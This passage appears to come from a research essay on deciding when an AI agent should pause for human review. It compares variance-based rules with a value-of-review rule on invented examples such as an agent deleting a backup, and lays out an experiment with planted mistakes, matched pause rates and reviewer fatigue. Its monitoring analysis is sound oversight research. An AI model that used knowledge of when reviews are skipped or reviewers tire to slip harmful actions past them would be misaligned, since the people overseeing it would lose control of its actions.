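The two-minute figure for a pause leaves out any effect on later reviews. Suppose the user will review ten more requests that day, each as risky as the backup deletion. If each review lowers later detection by 2 percentage points, as in the declining part of Turan's curve, one more pause now adds 10 × 0.02 × 20 = 4 minutes. The alert reviewer's check of the backup would then no longer be worthwhile, though asking about the project still would be. But a fall from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts is only about 0.24 points per prompt, which adds about half a minute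 and changes none of the decisions in the table.

### What variance would recommend

Variance puts the same three decisions in a different order.

| Decision | Gain from review (minutes) | True variance (squared minutes) | Usual variance in 20 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | 0 | 25 | About 25 |
| Project choice | 27 | 900 | About 900 |
| Backup | 1.0 to 3.4 | 19,600 | 0 |

Ranking by true variance puts the backup far above the project choice, although asking about the project is worth at least eight times as much. In a sample of 20 rollouts, the loss usually doesn't appear, so the backup ranks last.

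If the software had the true variances, a threshold between 25 and 900 would give the same decisions as the combined rule with an alert reviewer. But this agreement depends on the numbers. If a bad query wasted 100 minutes, its variance would be 2,500, well above the project choice's, and the user still couldn't help. The variance of the backup deletion also stays the same when the reviewer gets tired, while the value of asking falls by more than two thirds.

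### A fair test

These figures are invented, so they can't show which rule would work best with real agents and reviewers. To find out, researchers could have the same agent attempt the same tasks from identical copies of the environment, with a different rule deciding when to pause each time. They would compare outcome variance with

- random pauses
- a fixed list of action types
- the agent's confidence
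- a learned predictor of intervention value, which estimates the gain that the combined rule needs.

They could also test between-action variance separately, since it should avoid many of the needless pauses that total variance causes.

When rules are compared, each should pause the agent equally often. A fixed list pauses the agent whenever a listed action comes up, so the number of pauses under the list can be the target for the other rules. Researchers would choose the thresholds on practice tasks, then keep them fixed. Actions that need consent would pause the agent under every rule and wouldn't count towards the total.

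The comparison is worth repeating with different numbers of pauses, because a rule may do well only when it interrupts rarely. When Li and colleagues let their learned monitor, VoS, intervene in almost every attempt, its benefit shrank in nine of 12 settings.

The reviewers should know things that the agent doesn't, so they would need to work on the projects or study them beforehand. The researchers would assign reviewers to rules at random and not tell them which rule had chosen a request. Sessions should run well past 50 requests, or the test may end before fatigue has much effect.

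Serious mistakes are rare, so the researchers would have to plant some. Dissanayake and colleagues' mix of correct work, visible failures and hidden mistakes is a useful model. The planted mistakes should go into the agent's actions before a rule decides whether to pause, so that the experiment tests both whether the rule pauses at the right step and whether the reviewer notices the problem. Most requests should be harmless, because reviewers may look harder when half of them are bad.

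Some tasks will turn out differently by luck when the agent runs again from the same step. VoS beat five other methods in 11 of 12 settings, but in 10 after Li and colleagues subtracted this change. To separate the effect of a review from luck, at a random sample of pauses the software should also run a copy of the task in which the agent continues without a review.

Researchers also need to know when a rule should have paused the agent but didn't. Kiyani and colleagues' method calls for support at a small random share of the steps it would otherwise skip. If that share is 5%, each of these calls that proves useful counts as about 20 missed opportunities in the estimate. Their software learned from this feedback as it ran, and its scores matched the agents' own rate of missed support with fewer calls in all 12 combinations of task and model, although the support came from simulations or a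 stronger model. In a test with people, every rule should get the same number of these extra reviews.

The predictor would first have to learn from human reviews of separate tasks. The main comparison would then need about 1,250 tasks per rule to detect a rise in task success from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With three pauses per task and 30 seconds per review, each rule would require about 3,750 reviews, or 31 hours of reviewing. Using the same tasks for every rule should reduce these numbers somewhat.

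For each rule, the researchers should record

- task success, including how many failures the reviews prevented and how many successes they ruined, as Vasudev and colleagues did for their critic
- harmful actions that went ahead, and what each one cost
- harmless actions that reviewers rejected
- reviewing time, the agent's waiting time and the computation used for rollouts
- the share of planted mistakes caught at different points in a session
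- reviewers' ratings of their workload and of their confidence in each decision.

Evaluations should count harmful actions that never reached a reviewer separately from those that a reviewer approved. A better rule for when to pause could reduce the number that go unreviewed, but whether a reviewer approves a harmful action depends more on the request and the reviewer. Evaluations should also measure reviewers' time, because two rules can pause the agent equally often and still take up very different amounts of it.
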